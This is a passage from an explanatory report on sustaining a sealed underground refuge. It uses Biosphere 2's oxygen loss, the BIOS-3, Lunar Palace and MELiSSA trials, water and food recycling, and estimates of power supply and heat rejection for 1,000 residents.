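Some of the carbon dioxide had gone into limestone made by a machine the crew used, which could release the gas again by heating the limestone to 950 °C. Nelson and colleagues calculate that this limestone held the equivalent of 0.9 percentage points of oxygen. Oxygen had fallen by 4.9 points by then, so the machine accounted for less than a fifth of the loss. The researchers considered two explanations for the rest. Iron, sulphur or nitrogen compounds in the soil might be taking up oxygen without giving off carbon dioxide, or microbes might be producing carbon dioxide that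 then turned into limestone elsewhere in the building.

Severinghaus and colleagues settled the matter in a 1994 paper, *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2*. They used carbon isotopes, forms of carbon with slightly different masses. The mix of isotopes varies from one source to another, so it can help show where carbon came from and where it ended up. Nelson (2018), in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, recalls that someone also made the unusual suggestion of checking the bare concrete inside the building. Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form limestone:

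Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

The concrete had absorbed the missing carbon dioxide, along with the oxygen that microbes had taken from the air to make it. Hawkins, a developer who built a computer simulation of Biosphere 2, notes that the two processes together looked like a single unknown consumer of oxygen. The high concentration of carbon dioxide made the problem worse, because concrete can then absorb far more of the gas.

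If the builders had coated the concrete, the microbes would still have used the oxygen, but carbon dioxide would have built up in the air, so the crew would have had a much earlier warning. To fix the imbalance, the builders needed less organic matter in the soil, more plant growth, or a machine that could extract oxygen from the captured carbon dioxide.

The same problem could arise in an underground refuge, which would probably contain a lot of concrete. Its builders could cover the concrete with steel or an airtight coating, which would also help keep the reinforcing bars from rusting. They could also grow crops in water instead of deep soil, and track oxygen and carbon dioxide together to catch any mismatch early.

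### How a leakier building would have hidden the loss

If outside air had leaked in faster, the crew might never have noticed the problem. Fresh air brings in oxygen, and brings in more the further the inside level falls. The level therefore settles where the leak replaces exactly what is lost:

final shortfall = daily loss ÷ leak rate

Biosphere 2's oxygen level fell by 0.014 percentage points a day. If outside air had replaced 1% of its air each day through leaks, the shortfall would have stopped growing at 1.4 points, leaving 19.5% oxygen, which feels like being at an altitude of 600 metres. With a leak rate of 10% a day, the limit would have been 0.14 points.

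Dempster ran a fuller version of this calculation with the measured oxygen curve and concluded that a leak rate of 1% a day would have hidden the decline. Earlier Russian and American test chambers leaked between 1% and 10% a day. Their crews could have lived comfortably in a system that used slightly more oxygen than it produced, because air leaking in from outside would have replaced the loss. A refuge surrounded by poisoned or oxygen-poor air could not be replenished this way, so a trial in a leaky building can make a design look safer than it is.

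With less air per person, imbalances develop faster but are easier to spot. If Turyshev's habitat lost as much oxygen per resident as Biosphere 2 did, the oxygen level in its living space would fall by about 3.5 percentage points a day. The residents would detect the drop within hours but have only a few days to fix it.

Trace gases can also build up in a sealed building. In the first ten months, Nelson and colleagues found 130 of them, given off by plants, soil and equipment. Soil microbes probably broke many of them down, and the levels stayed safe enough that the crew never had to turn on a system for pumping air through the farm soil. Nitrous oxide was a worse problem. Sunlight destroys it in the stratosphere, but nothing inside the building could destroy it. According to Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*, nitrous oxide reached a level that could disrupt vitamin B12 and damage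 the brain.

### Hunger, extinctions and quarrels

The crew grew about 80% of their food over the two years. In the first year each person ate an average of 2,125 kilocalories a day, with 69 grams of protein and 29 grams of fat, while doing hard physical work. The farm produced 6.6 tonnes of food that year, including 1,335 kilograms of sweet potatoes and just over a tonne of bananas, but only 67 kilograms of meat, fish and eggs. Farming and preparing food took about a third of the crew's time.

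Biosphere 2's farm had 250 square metres per person, five times what Turyshev allows. But his crops grow under lamps for 16 hours a day, while Biosphere 2's glass and frame blocked about half the sunlight. The first months were also unusually cloudy, and mites and worms attacked the crops. The crew had to open a three-month store of food that the managers had secretly put inside before closure. The crew also ate so many sweet potatoes that their skin turned orange. Mark Nelson, one of the eight crew members, called the diet "healthy starvation", according to the Environmental Law Institute. The crew lost weight, and their cholesterol and blood pressure fell.

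Macmillan reports that more than a third of the species died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects. The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that bees may have died because the glass blocked the ultraviolet light they need. Cockroaches and ants multiplied, and morning glory vines smothered food crops. Trees grew brittle because there was too little wind to strengthen their wood. Nelson explains that the designers had put in more species than could survive so that if one died, another could take over its role. But this strategy can't replace pollinators if the same problem, such as missing ultraviolet light, affects them all.

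Nelson admits there were serious tensions in the crew, made worse by a power struggle among the managers outside. He denies that anyone sabotaged the building or other people's work, saying everyone knew their lives depended on it. Ten months into the mission, the scientific advisory board criticized the project's vague goals and the crew's lack of scientific expertise. The board later resigned as a group.

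The power struggle eventually led to the seal being broken. A second crew of seven entered in March 1994. A month later Bass and Steve Bannon, an investment banker he had hired to stem the project's losses, dismissed Allen and the other leaders. Before dawn on 4 April, two members of the first crew opened five of the doors and smashed glass panels in the ventilation system. They said they feared that the new managers could not keep the people inside safe. The second crew stayed, but the mission ended in September after only six months. Allen, Nelson and Alling blame the new managers for ending it in *The Legacy of Biosphere 2 for the Study of Biospherics*. Neither bad air nor a lack of food had forced anyone out. Better engineering won't protect a refuge from disputes among its owners.

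### Whether Biosphere 2 failed

Many scientists called the project a failure. The ecologist Rebecca Stewart and her colleagues, quoted by The New York Times, wrote that it could not supply enough air, drinkable water or food for just eight people. They were right about food and air, but the criticism about water seems unfair, since the crew drank the same recycled water for two years and stayed well. If oxygen had kept falling at the same average rate, it would have been below 11% by the end of the mission, comparable to the air above 5,000 metres.

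Supplies also came in from outside. A crew member who cut off the tip of her finger left for surgery and came back with a bag of computer parts and film. Staff later delivered seeds, vitamins and mousetraps about twice a month. Reporters treated both the deliveries and the machine that removed carbon dioxide as signs of cheating. The machine is a poor reason for complaint, since any sensible refuge would have one. The deliveries matter more because they meant the trial did not test whether the habitat could support its crew independently, even for two years.

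Dempster considered the project "a tremendous success", according to Physics Today's *Lessons learnt from the Biosphere 2 experiment* (2009), and pointed to the hundreds of papers about it. Its defenders say the point was to learn. Allen and Nelson (1999) list the aims of the first mission: to grow all the crew's food, keep trace gases at safe levels, recycle all waste and water, hold leakage below 10% a year, and work out the cause if any of these failed. The list does not include maintaining the oxygen level. The crew missed the food target by a fifth. The builders met the leakage target, and nobody could have traced the oxygen loss if they hadn't.

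The defenders also argue that the system needed more time. The ecologist H.T. Odum, whom Allen and colleagues quote, thought the soil microbes were slowing down and that plant growth would eventually catch up. The evidence is mixed. Engel and Odum (1999), in *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations*, analysed measurements from January and February 1995, more than three years after the first closure. Living things in the building were still using about 9% more oxygen than the plants produced. Those are dim months, so the balance over a whole year may have been better, but the original crew could not have waited three years to find out.

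The second crew got much higher crop yields, which supports the view that practice helps. Much of the other evidence may be lost. Thousands of sensors recorded conditions inside, but Nelson says researchers have published only a small fraction of the data, and the University of Arizona, which now owns the building, says it never received the archives.

Biosphere 2 failed as a trial of a refuge because its crew needed oxygen and supplies from outside, which would not be available to a refuge. Its most useful result was to reveal a fault that would have gone unnoticed in a leakier chamber. Later trials have been better at keeping the air breathable. Turyshev notes that Lunar Palace 365, a Chinese experiment, recovered all its crew's oxygen for 370 days.

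### What two years can show about permanent living

A two-year trial can expose any imbalance large enough to do harm within two years. It can also show whether a farm feeds its crew through two winters and how well a small group gets along. Biosphere 2 did all of this for one building and one group of healthy adult volunteers, who could leave for a hospital when they needed treatment.

Slower changes are much harder to detect. If a habitat lost oxygen at one part per million a day, the level would fall by only 0.07 percentage points in two years, and the crew might mistake that for instrument error. Over a century it would fall by 3.7 points. In Biosphere 2, salt was building up in one farm plot after 18 months and the rice paddies were losing nitrogen, though neither had yet hurt the harvest much. Some processes also change after a few years. Concrete, for instance, can absorb only so much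 carbon dioxide, and once it can absorb no more, the gas starts to build up in the air.

Rare breakdowns cause a similar problem. If fatal breakdowns happened at random about once every ten years, a two-year trial would have an 82% chance of passing without one. To be 95% confident that they happen less than once a century, engineers would need about 300 years of operation without a fatal breakdown. They could get the same total by running 30 habitats for ten years each, but would miss any fault that takes longer than ten years to appear.

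## Recycling water and producing food

Water and food make up most of the weight of what people consume, and a permanent refuge has to recover both from its own waste. The International Space Station uses physicochemical life support, which recycles air and water with machines and chemical reactions. It recovers nearly all of the crew's water but produces no food. Bioregenerative life support uses plants and microbes to recycle air, water and waste and to produce food, but in a closed building the plants need a great deal of electric light.

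### Recovering water with machines

The space station collects the crew's urine and the moisture that their breath and sweat add to the cabin air. A still boils the urine at low pressure, which leaves brine. Another machine holds the brine in a bladder with a membrane and blows warm, dry air over it. Water vapour passes through the membrane into the cabin, where dehumidifiers collect it. All the water then goes through filters and a catalytic reactor that breaks down trace contaminants. If sensors detect that the water isn't clean enough, the system processes it again.

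According to NASA, the brine processor raised total water recovery from 93–94% to 98%. Its makers designed it for a one-year trial, and *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports that it had been running for three years. Turyshev applies the 98% rate to 1,000 people who each use 4 kilograms of water a day:

water lost = 1,000 × 4 kg × 365 × (1 − 0.98) = 29,200 kg a year

At the station's earlier rate, the annual loss would be about 95 tonnes. If the recycler were down 1% of the time and residents discarded their wastewater during those outages, the annual loss would rise from 29 tonnes to 43.5. These amounts are manageable. A century of losses at 29 tonnes a year would fill slightly more than one Olympic swimming pool, and a refuge with access to groundwater or ice wouldn't need to store that much.

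But 4 kilograms of water a day covers little more than drinking, cooking and brushing teeth. In Lunar Palace 365, the year-long Chinese trial, each person used 18.6 kilograms a day. At that rate, 1,000 people recovering 98% of their water would lose 136 tonnes a year.

Making oxygen from water, as the station does, uses another 0.95 kilograms of water per person a day, or 345 tonnes a year for 1,000 people. The residents would replace some of it, because their bodies produce water when they break down food. O'Sullivan and colleagues put this surplus at 0.48 kilograms per person a day, or 175 tonnes a year for the whole habitat. A Sabatier reactor like the station's old one could return up to 172 tonnes more. The habitat would then recover almost as much water as it used, but only because the food brings in hydrogen from outside. Without the reactor, it would be short by about 170 tonnes a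 year, nearly six times the loss from wastewater.

Food is the larger gap. Astronauts on the station depend on food deliveries, and 1,000 people eat about 226 tonnes of food a year by dry weight. Stored food works only for a while because it loses nutrients. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a study of space food in which vitamins A, C, B1 and B6 broke down over three years of storage. The food may have had too little potassium, calcium, vitamin D and vitamin K even when it was fresh.

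### How contaminants build up in recycled water

A habitat that recovers all its water can still end up with water that is unsafe to drink, because substances that the treatment doesn't remove build up. Turyshev gives an example in which 10 cubic metres of circulating water gains 1 milligram of such a substance a day. Its concentration rises by 0.1 micrograms per litre each day and after 100 days reaches 10 micrograms per litre, the World Health Organization's guideline limit for lead. If 1,000 people share the water, this happens even if each of them adds only 1 microgram a day.

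If treatment removes some of the substance, the concentration levels off where removal matches supply:

final concentration = amount added per day ÷ volume of water fully cleaned per day

The habitat has to clean the equivalent of 100 litres of water a day to hold the substance at 10 micrograms per litre. The residents produce 4,000 litres of wastewater a day, so a filter that removed only 2.5% of the substance on each pass would be enough. The danger comes from substances that the treatment does not remove at all. Filters also fill up, and the residents then have to destroy the collected material or store it away from the water supply.

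Discarding some wastewater helps limit the build-up of contaminants. If the habitat discarded 2% of its wastewater, contaminants included, the concentration would never exceed 12.5 micrograms per litre. At 100% recovery, no contaminants would leave this way.

In BIOS-3, a sealed habitat in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, levels of nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the crops and their nutrient solution rose 10- to 20-fold during a four-month trial in 1976–77 (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997, *Bios-3*). The metals came from solder, new steel, a porous water filter and the catalyst in an air cleaner, but none reached a harmful level. The team changed the parts before the next trial, and the metals no longer accumulated in the plants, at least over five months.

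### Growing food in sealed trials

The Krasnoyarsk scientists began with algae. In 1965 they connected a sealed cabin to 18 litres of *Chlorella*, spread over 8 square metres under three 6-kilowatt lamps. The algae kept the air fresh for one person. Algae are hardy, since a single surviving cell can regrow the whole culture, but they contain almost no carbohydrate. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*, estimate that algae can provide only 5–10% of a normal diet.

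BIOS-3, built underground in 1972, had rooms for crops as well as living quarters. Wheat supplied most of the starch, and chufa, a sedge with fatty tubers, supplied the oil. The crew grew plants of several ages at once to keep the harvest and the oxygen supply steady. In the first trial, three people stayed inside for six months, and crops provided about a fifth of their calories during the first two months. In the last trial, in 1983–84, two men lived there for five months with 63 square metres of crops.

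The crews stayed healthy and their weight changed by no more than 830 grams, whereas the people in Biosphere 2 went hungry despite having a much larger farm. But the healthy crews also received dried meat through an airlock once a month. The scientists had hardly considered a vegetarian crew because, they said, Siberians must have meat.

Beihang University in Beijing later built Lunar Palace 1. According to *How to establish a bioregenerative life support system for long-term crewed missions* (2016), its first long trial, in 2014, lasted 105 days and involved 21 plant species. The three crew members also raised mealworms for protein. The Lunar Palace 365 trial followed in 2017–18 with 35 kinds of plants. Two groups of four took turns inside, for 60, 200 and 110 days, so nobody stayed for the whole 370 days. Microbes fermented straw and faeces, which returned carbon dioxide to the crops.

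The crops also purified the water. The crew watered them with treated wastewater, and the leaves gave off about 724 litres of vapour a day, nearly ten times what the crew used. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Water recycle system in an artificial closed ecosystem*, measured 146 to 329 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre in the treated household wastewater. That much nitrate makes the water a good fertilizer, but the American limit for drinking water is 10 milligrams per litre. The condensed vapour met drinking-water standards after further cleaning.

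| Trial | Crew | Duration | Crop area | Food grown inside, by dry weight | Closure for all materials, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, 1983–84 | 2 | 5 months | 63 m² | 77% | 95% |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2014 | 3 | 105 days | 69 m² | 55% | 97% |
| Lunar Palace 365, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days | 120 m² | 73% | 98.2% |

Gitelson and Lisovsky write that BIOS-3 regenerated 93% of its food, but Gitelson and Okladnikov (1997) specify in *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* that this was 93% of the plant part of the diet. The 77% in the table comes from the balance sheet in Salisbury and colleagues' paper, which includes the meat.

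### What 98% closure counts

The 98.2% figure for Lunar Palace 365 is the weight of everything the habitat recycled divided by the weight of everything it used. Nearly all of that weight was water. Each person used 18.6 kilograms of it a day, compared with about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen and 0.62 kilograms of dry food for a typical adult. With those amounts, a crew that recycled all its water and oxygen but grew no food would still reach 97%, and longer showers would raise that percentage further.

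Lunar Palace 365 recovered all its oxygen and needed no outside water. It brought in 27% of its food, and at that rate 1,000 people would need 61 tonnes a year from outside. Microbes broke down 67% of the solid waste, up from 41% in 2014. The trial's 99.7% recovery rate for urine appears to count only water, since it matches the 7,110 grams of water distilled from 7,130 grams of urine a day. The crew stored the dried residue, and Zhao and colleagues describe the recovery of nitrogen from urine as partial.

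Most of the savings in BIOS-3 also came from recycling water and oxygen. Recycling cut the supplies the crew needed from 13.1 kilograms a day to 0.6, the 95% reduction shown in the table. Supplies other than water and oxygen fell only from 0.96 kilograms a day to 0.6, or 38%, because the crops needed 0.35 kilograms of fertilizer a day. The crew dried and stored their faeces and burned the straw but never returned the ash to the plants, so the system retained only about 20% of its minerals and 40% of its nitrogen.

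Salisbury and colleagues call materials that get stuck like this "deadlock substances", and argue that no system can avoid them completely. A permanent refuge could run out of phosphorus, for example. Turyshev assumes that each person needs a gram a day, so 1,000 residents would take in 365 kilograms a year. If the habitat recovered 99% of that, it would lose 3.65 kilograms a year, and a reserve of 365 kilograms would last a century. At 20% recovery, the same reserve would last 15 months.

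The missing minerals are still in the building, in ash and dried waste, so better chemistry could recover them. The Krasnoyarsk team extracted many of them just by soaking the inedible parts of plants in water. Acid can recover more, but the refuge would need a supply of it.

### MELiSSA

The European Space Agency has worked on the waste problem since 1989 in a programme called MELiSSA, short for Micro-Ecological Life Support System Alternative. *Plant and microbial science and technology as cornerstones to Bioregenerative Life Support* divides the parts of any biological loop into producers, consumers and recyclers. MELiSSA splits the recycling among three groups of bacteria in separate tanks, so that engineers can measure and control each step. Its loop has five compartments:

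1. Heat-loving bacteria break down faeces, straw and other waste without oxygen. They produce fatty acids, ammonia and carbon dioxide.
2. Bacteria that get their energy from light consume the fatty acids.
3. Other bacteria turn the ammonia into nitrate, which plants absorb more safely.
4. Crops and spirulina, an edible cyanobacterium, take up the nitrate and carbon dioxide and produce food and oxygen. The crops also purify water.
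5. The crew eat, breathe, drink and produce the waste that goes back to the start.

This design targets the losses that kept BIOS-3 dependent on fertilizer, but nobody has lived in the complete loop. In *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) write that the programme has produced a lot of research but has never come close to a closed test with people. In *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration*, Esposito, Tonietti and colleagues (2026) list fully closed MELiSSA loops among technologies tested only in laboratories and similar settings on Earth.

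Porterfield and colleagues report that NASA planned a large test habitat called BIO-Plex, then cancelled the programme and demolished the facility after a change of strategy in 2004. China's Lunar Palace drew partly on the published plans. They consider China the leader in the field and say that no other country has an official programme to build a complete biological loop for a Moon or Mars base.

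### The cost of crops under lamps

To light each resident's 50 square metres of crops for 16 hours a day, Turyshev allows 200 watts per square metre:

average lighting power = 50 m² × 200 W/m² × 16/24 = 6,670 watts per person

A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day supplies 121 watts, so only 1.8% of the electricity becomes food energy. The lamps waste some of the power, the leaves capture only a little of the light, and much of each plant is inedible. In BIOS-3, about two-thirds of the wheat by dry weight was straw, roots and chaff. Nearly all the remaining energy becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove.

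Lighting the crops for 1,000 people takes an average of 6.67 megawatts. Turyshev gives a range of 3 to 20 megawatts, depending on the crop area and the strength of the lamps. BIOS-3 used about 400 kilowatts for two or three people, at least 20 times as much per person, though its old xenon lamps were never switched off. Turyshev notes that growers have yet to demonstrate the yields he needs at his lighting level.

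The trials give some support for the 50 square metres. In all three trials in the table, dividing the crop area per person by the share of food grown inside gives about 41 square metres for a full diet. The Lunar Palace 365 crews averaged about 2,070 kilocalories a day, and scaling up to 2,500 brings the area to 50. Other trials needed more space. A Japanese pair who grew over 90% of their food for 28 days had 75 square metres each, or about 80 for a full diet. A Chinese crew of four grew 55% of their food on 260 square metres in a 180-day test, equivalent to 118 square metres per person for a full diet. Fifty is therefore a good result, and a refuge should allow more space per person.

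Meat would add a lot to a refuge's energy needs. Salisbury and colleagues report that cattle and sheep convert less than 3% of the energy in their feed into meat, while turkeys convert 19%. If a refuge fed cattle on crops grown for people, a daily 100-kilocalorie portion of beef (about 40 grams) would need about 10 kilowatts of lighting, more than the rest of the diet combined. Mealworms, or fish raised on plant waste, would need far less energy.

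The farm also handles far more water than the residents do. At the rate measured in a NASA wheat chamber, Turyshev's five hectares of crops would give off 225 tonnes of vapour a day, compared with 4 tonnes of water for the residents. A 1% loss would amount to 821 tonnes a year. To limit the farm's loss to the residents' 29 tonnes, the condensers and pumps would have to recover 99.96% of the vapour. They would also have to run almost continuously. Turyshev calculates that if condensation stopped in one of ten farm sections, the humidity there would rise from 60% to 80% in about seven minutes.

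Crops can fail too. Replacing the output of one section of the farm for 120 days would take 7.4 tonnes of dry food. To survive the loss of the whole farm, residents would need to store 74 tonnes, along with seeds, and replace the food every few years as its vitamins broke down.

### Food from microbes and chemical reactors

Some bacteria grow in the dark on hydrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and ammonia, so producing food from them avoids the energy lost in lamps and leaves. They need about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen for each kilogram of dry cells. Making that hydrogen by splitting water takes about 22 kilowatt-hours, and the cells contain roughly 4.7 kilowatt-hours of food energy. About 21% of the electricity therefore ends up as food, before counting the power for stirring, cooling and drying. On the same basis, supplying 2,500 kilocalories a day would take about 0.6 kilowatts per person,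 compared with 6.7 kilowatts for crops.

Nobody could live on these bacteria alone, because they are mostly protein and contain a lot of nucleic acid. The body turns nucleic acid into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout and kidney stones. If the bacteria provided 15% of a resident's calories, they would save a kilowatt of lighting and use about a tenth of a kilowatt.

Algae and cyanobacteria have a similar limit. *On the Way to Mars* gives spirulina's protein content as 55–70%, and Salisbury and colleagues report that eating large amounts of *Chlorella* made both animals and people ill. The reactors are fairly compact. Esposito and colleagues cite a *Chlorella* reactor that produced up to 1.29 grams of dry cells per litre a day. At that rate, 480 litres would match the weight of one person's food. The best oxygen output they cite for a spirulina reactor implies that each person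 would need about 920 litres. Both cultures need light, so they save less electricity than bacteria that live on hydrogen.

Chemical reactors could supply the fats and carbohydrates that microbes lack. If every reaction worked perfectly, more than half the electricity used to make hydrogen would end up as food energy in fat or sugar. Real reactors would be less efficient, but they could lose most of that energy and still produce more food energy from the same electricity than crops grown under lamps. Fat is easier to make than sugar because the simplest reactions for making sugar produce a mixture, much of which people can't digest. Germany made margarine from coal during the Second World War, and the same chemistry can start from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Neither fat nor sugar supplies protein, fibre or most vitamins.

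Bacterial and synthetic foods are much less ready for use than crops. O'Sullivan and colleagues' 2026 review covers ways to make sugars and other foods from carbon dioxide, but space station crews still eat food from Earth. Esposito and colleagues note that several small plant-growing units have worked on the station. None of the long sealed trials fed its crew mainly on bacteria or synthetic food, so there is no evidence of how such a diet would affect children, or adults over many years.

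A mixed diet looks more practical. If reactors supplied 35% of the calories as fat and 15% as bacterial protein, crops would need to supply only half, and the power needed to light crops for 1,000 people would fall by about 3.3 megawatts. The reactors might use a few tenths of a megawatt. They could also restart within days of a crop failure, whereas a new wheat crop takes months.

However, the reactors would make the refuge more dependent on parts that wear out, such as catalysts and the membranes that split water. Gitelson and Lisovsky say that machines, rather than biological problems, caused every breakdown they recorded in many years of work on closed systems. Crops also need machines, but they produce their own seeds. A refuge that couldn't make new catalysts would still need enough crop area to feed everyone.

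## Supplying power and getting rid of heat

The electricity a sealed habitat uses ends up as heat inside it. Even the small share that crops store as food becomes body heat after people eat it. A refuge therefore needs a way to move heat out, called heat rejection, as well as a power supply. Underground, heat rejection is harder than supplying power.

### How much power 1,000 people need

Turyshev's habitat uses an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity to keep its residents alive, and 19.5 megawatts if it also makes its own replacement equipment:

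| Use | Average power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Crop lighting | 6.67 |
| Drying the farm's air | 2.12 |
| Cleaning air and water | 1.5 |
| Food processing, homes, clinic and computers | 1.0 |
| Circulation in the farm and living space | 0.5 |
| Making equipment | 7.75 |

Without manufacturing, this comes to 11.8 kilowatts per person, about eight times US electricity use per person for all purposes. The farm uses most of it. Replacing half the crops with synthetic fat and bacterial protein would save about 1 megawatt on drying the air, and also the power for those crops' lamps.

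The power for manufacturing is less certain, since nobody has run a factory like this. Turyshev's estimate of total power ranges from 13.5 to 59 megawatts, depending on how long equipment lasts and how much energy is needed to make it. Demand also varies over the day. If all the farm's lamps were on at the same time, the 19.5-megawatt habitat would draw 22.9 megawatts for 16 hours and much less for the other eight. Lighting the farm in three staggered shifts would even out the demand.

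### Fission, geothermal and solar power

A fission reactor needs very little fuel. Turyshev assumes a reactor that turns 20.5% of its heat into electricity, so supplying 19.5 megawatts of power takes 95.5 megawatts of heat. Producing that heat would split 37 kilograms of fuel a year. Only about a twentieth of the fuel in an ordinary power reactor splits before it needs replacing, so a century's supply would be about 80 tonnes. Some naval reactors of similar size run for about 30 years on one load of fuel. A refuge could store fuel for a very long time, but making more would require uranium mining and enrichment.

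Reactors of this size are routine on Earth but not in space. Turyshev notes that the KRUSTY experiment tested a reactor of about a kilowatt, and that an earlier NASA design for the Moon would supply 40 kilowatts. The habitat needs about 490 times as much power as that design would supply.

Geothermal power needs no fuel, but a plant can exhaust the heat in the rock around it. ASHRAE's *Geothermal Energy* attributes the Earth's internal heat to radioactive decay and explains that only some regions have high temperatures near the surface. Elsewhere, heat flows up at only about 0.065 watts per square metre. A plant that turned 10% of the heat into electricity would need the natural flow from 3,000 square kilometres to supply 19.5 megawatts, so in practice it would use up heat stored in the rock. Cooling a cubic kilometre of rock by 100 °C would run the plant for about 40 years, after which the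 residents would have to drill somewhere else.

Solar panels need no fuel, but they have to be outside the habitat. Turyshev's figures imply that generating 19.5 megawatts would take 4.8 hectares of panels in unbroken sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun. On Earth's surface, night, cloud and the angle of the Sun raise that to about 50 hectares. Smoke or a swarm of solar collectors could block the light, and a competing economy could take the land. Solar power also needs heavy storage. Turyshev calculates that a lunar settlement would need 13,440 tonnes of batteries, or about 1,800 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen for fuel cells, to supply 10 megawatts through the 14-day night.

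| Source | How long the energy lasts | Dependence on the outside | Heat to reject for 19.5 megawatts of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Decades per core, or a century with about 80 tonnes of fuel | New fuel eventually, and somewhere to send heat | 59 to 96 megawatts |
| Geothermal | About 40 years per cubic kilometre of hot rock | Suitable rock, new wells, and somewhere to send heat | About 195 megawatts |
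| Solar | As long as sunlight reaches working panels | Exposed panels, and storage for darkness | 19.5 megawatts, since the panels shed the rest outside |

The lower figure for fission assumes a steam plant that turns a third of the reactor's heat into electricity, as power stations on Earth do. Fission suits an underground refuge best because it needs the least from outside and its fuel is easy to store.

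Relying on a single generator is unsafe. Turyshev considers four 10-megawatt generators. If one failed, the other three would cover the 22.9-megawatt peak. If two failed, the remaining 20 megawatts would still run everything except manufacturing, which peaks at 15.1 megawatts. But if the generators shared a cooling system or control software, one fault could disable all four.

### Why rock keeps heat in

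Suppose the habitat is in a spherical cavity with a radius of 50 metres. The cavity holds about 520,000 cubic metres, enough for the living space and for the 250,000 cubic metres of air in Turyshev's farm. Once the temperature of the surrounding rock has settled, the heat that escapes is

Q = 4πkRΔT

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity, R is the radius and ΔT is how much warmer the cavity is than distant rock. With k at 3 watts per metre per kelvin and a difference of 20 °C,

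Q = 4π × 3 × 50 × 20 = 38,000 watts

That much heat equals the body heat of about 300 people, at about 120 watts each, but the full power load of only two or three, depending on whether they make their own equipment. To shed 11.8 megawatts into the rock, the walls would have to be about 6,300 °C hotter than the rock, and the rock would melt long before that.

Fresh rock absorbs heat faster. If the walls were suddenly 20 °C warmer than the rock and stayed that way, the flow after a time t would be

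Q(t) = 38,000 watts × (1 + R ÷ √(παt))

where α, the thermal diffusivity, measures how quickly a change of temperature spreads. For ordinary rock it is about a millionth of a square metre per second. The cavity would lose 3.7 megawatts after a day, 230 kilowatts after a year, 98 kilowatts after ten years and 57 kilowatts after a century. A short trial underground would therefore make the cooling look far better than it would be for a permanent population.

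### Heat tests in mine refuges

American coal mines must have refuges that can keep trapped miners alive for 96 hours. The apparent temperature inside, which combines heat and humidity, must not exceed 35 °C. Ed Roscioli, who worked on such shelters, told a 2015 workshop that oxygen supply and carbon dioxide removal had been solved but temperature was still a problem (Roscioli (2015), in *Thermal Control in Mine Refuges*).

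The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tested a ten-person tent in a mine with the ventilation blocked, using heated barrels in place of miners. In *Effects of mine strata thermal behavior and mine initial temperatures*, Yantek, Yan and colleagues used the results to check a computer model, then ran it with 117 watts of heat per miner. In the model, the air warmed by 11.9 °C in 96 hours and was still warming at the end. When they assumed that the rock surface stayed at its original temperature, the air warmed by only 4.8 °C and its temperature levelled off within two days. In the real mine, rock more than 1.2 metres from the surface hardly warmed during the four days, so only a thin layer was absorbing the heat.

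The surrounding rock also affects how hot a refuge gets. In *Analysis of Heat Loss Mechanisms for Mobile Tent-Type Refuge Alternatives*, Bissert, Yantek and colleagues (2016) simulated the same tent in several kinds of mine, all starting at 15.6 °C. The apparent temperature inside reached 36.9 °C between shale and coal but only 30.4 °C in sandstone, which conducts heat better. If the mine started at 18.3 °C, the tent could safely hold only seven or eight people instead of ten.

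NIOSH also built a 60-person refuge about 30 metres underground, with a borehole that brought in air from the surface. The apparent temperature peaked at about 24 °C in an October 2015 test with cooled air, and reached 31 °C in an August 2016 test with uncooled air, which the blower had warmed enough to heat the refuge. Yantek, Homce and colleagues (2017), in *Heat/Humidity Tests of a Built-in-Place Refuge Alternative*, concluded that the room could exceed the limit when outdoor air reached about 30 °C. The successful cooling thus depended on the surface, which people sheltering from a ruined surface might not be able to rely on.

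Cooling without outside air has tighter limits. *Heat Mitigation for Underground Coal Mine Refuge Alternatives* (2023) reports tests in which a battery-powered air conditioner and very cold stored air each kept a tent below 35 °C in a mine at 29.4 °C. In a 30-person room at the same temperature, the stored air could keep only 12 miners safe.

These refuges had to remove about 170 watts of heat per person, including heat from the chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide. Turyshev's habitat produces about 70 times as much heat per person and has to keep removing it indefinitely.

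### Cold War heat sinks

Military engineers also had to remove heat from bunkers designed to close completely during a nuclear attack. One solution was to dump it into a large underground tank of water. The National Bureau of Standards' *Some Observations on the Use of Underground Reservoirs as Heat Sinks* (1972) describes tests in a water-filled tunnel about two metres square. Heaters warmed the water at 16 kilowatts for about ten days, and the surrounding rock absorbed nearly four-fifths of the heat.

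Rock helped much less in a full-sized reservoir. In the same study's example, a reservoir holds 5.7 million litres of water, which can warm by 28 °C, and takes in heat at 1.76 megawatts. It lasts 121 hours, and the rock adds only 16 of those. A wider tunnel holds much more water for each square metre of rock surface, so the rock absorbs a smaller share of the heat.

A reservoir like this would absorb the habitat's full 11.8 megawatts for only about 16 hours, but it would be a good buffer if the cooling failed. If all that heat went into the air, the temperature would rise by 1 °C about every 35 seconds. Walls and water would slow this, but the residents would still have to switch off the lamps quickly. With the lamps off, air and water processing and body heat would add about 1.6 megawatts, which the reservoir could absorb for around five days while the residents made repairs. Most crops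 can survive a few days in the dark, though the harvest would be somewhat smaller.

The US Navy considered pipes buried in soil instead. In *An Earth Heat Sink Concept for Underground Power Sources*, Garg (1973) calculated how much pipe and soil it would take to absorb about a megawatt of heat from a sealed 300-kilowatt diesel generator. Running the generator for one week would require nearly 16 kilometres of pipe in 5,800 cubic metres of ordinary soil. Three weeks would require three times as much soil. Garg doubted that anyone would design an emergency system to run for much longer.

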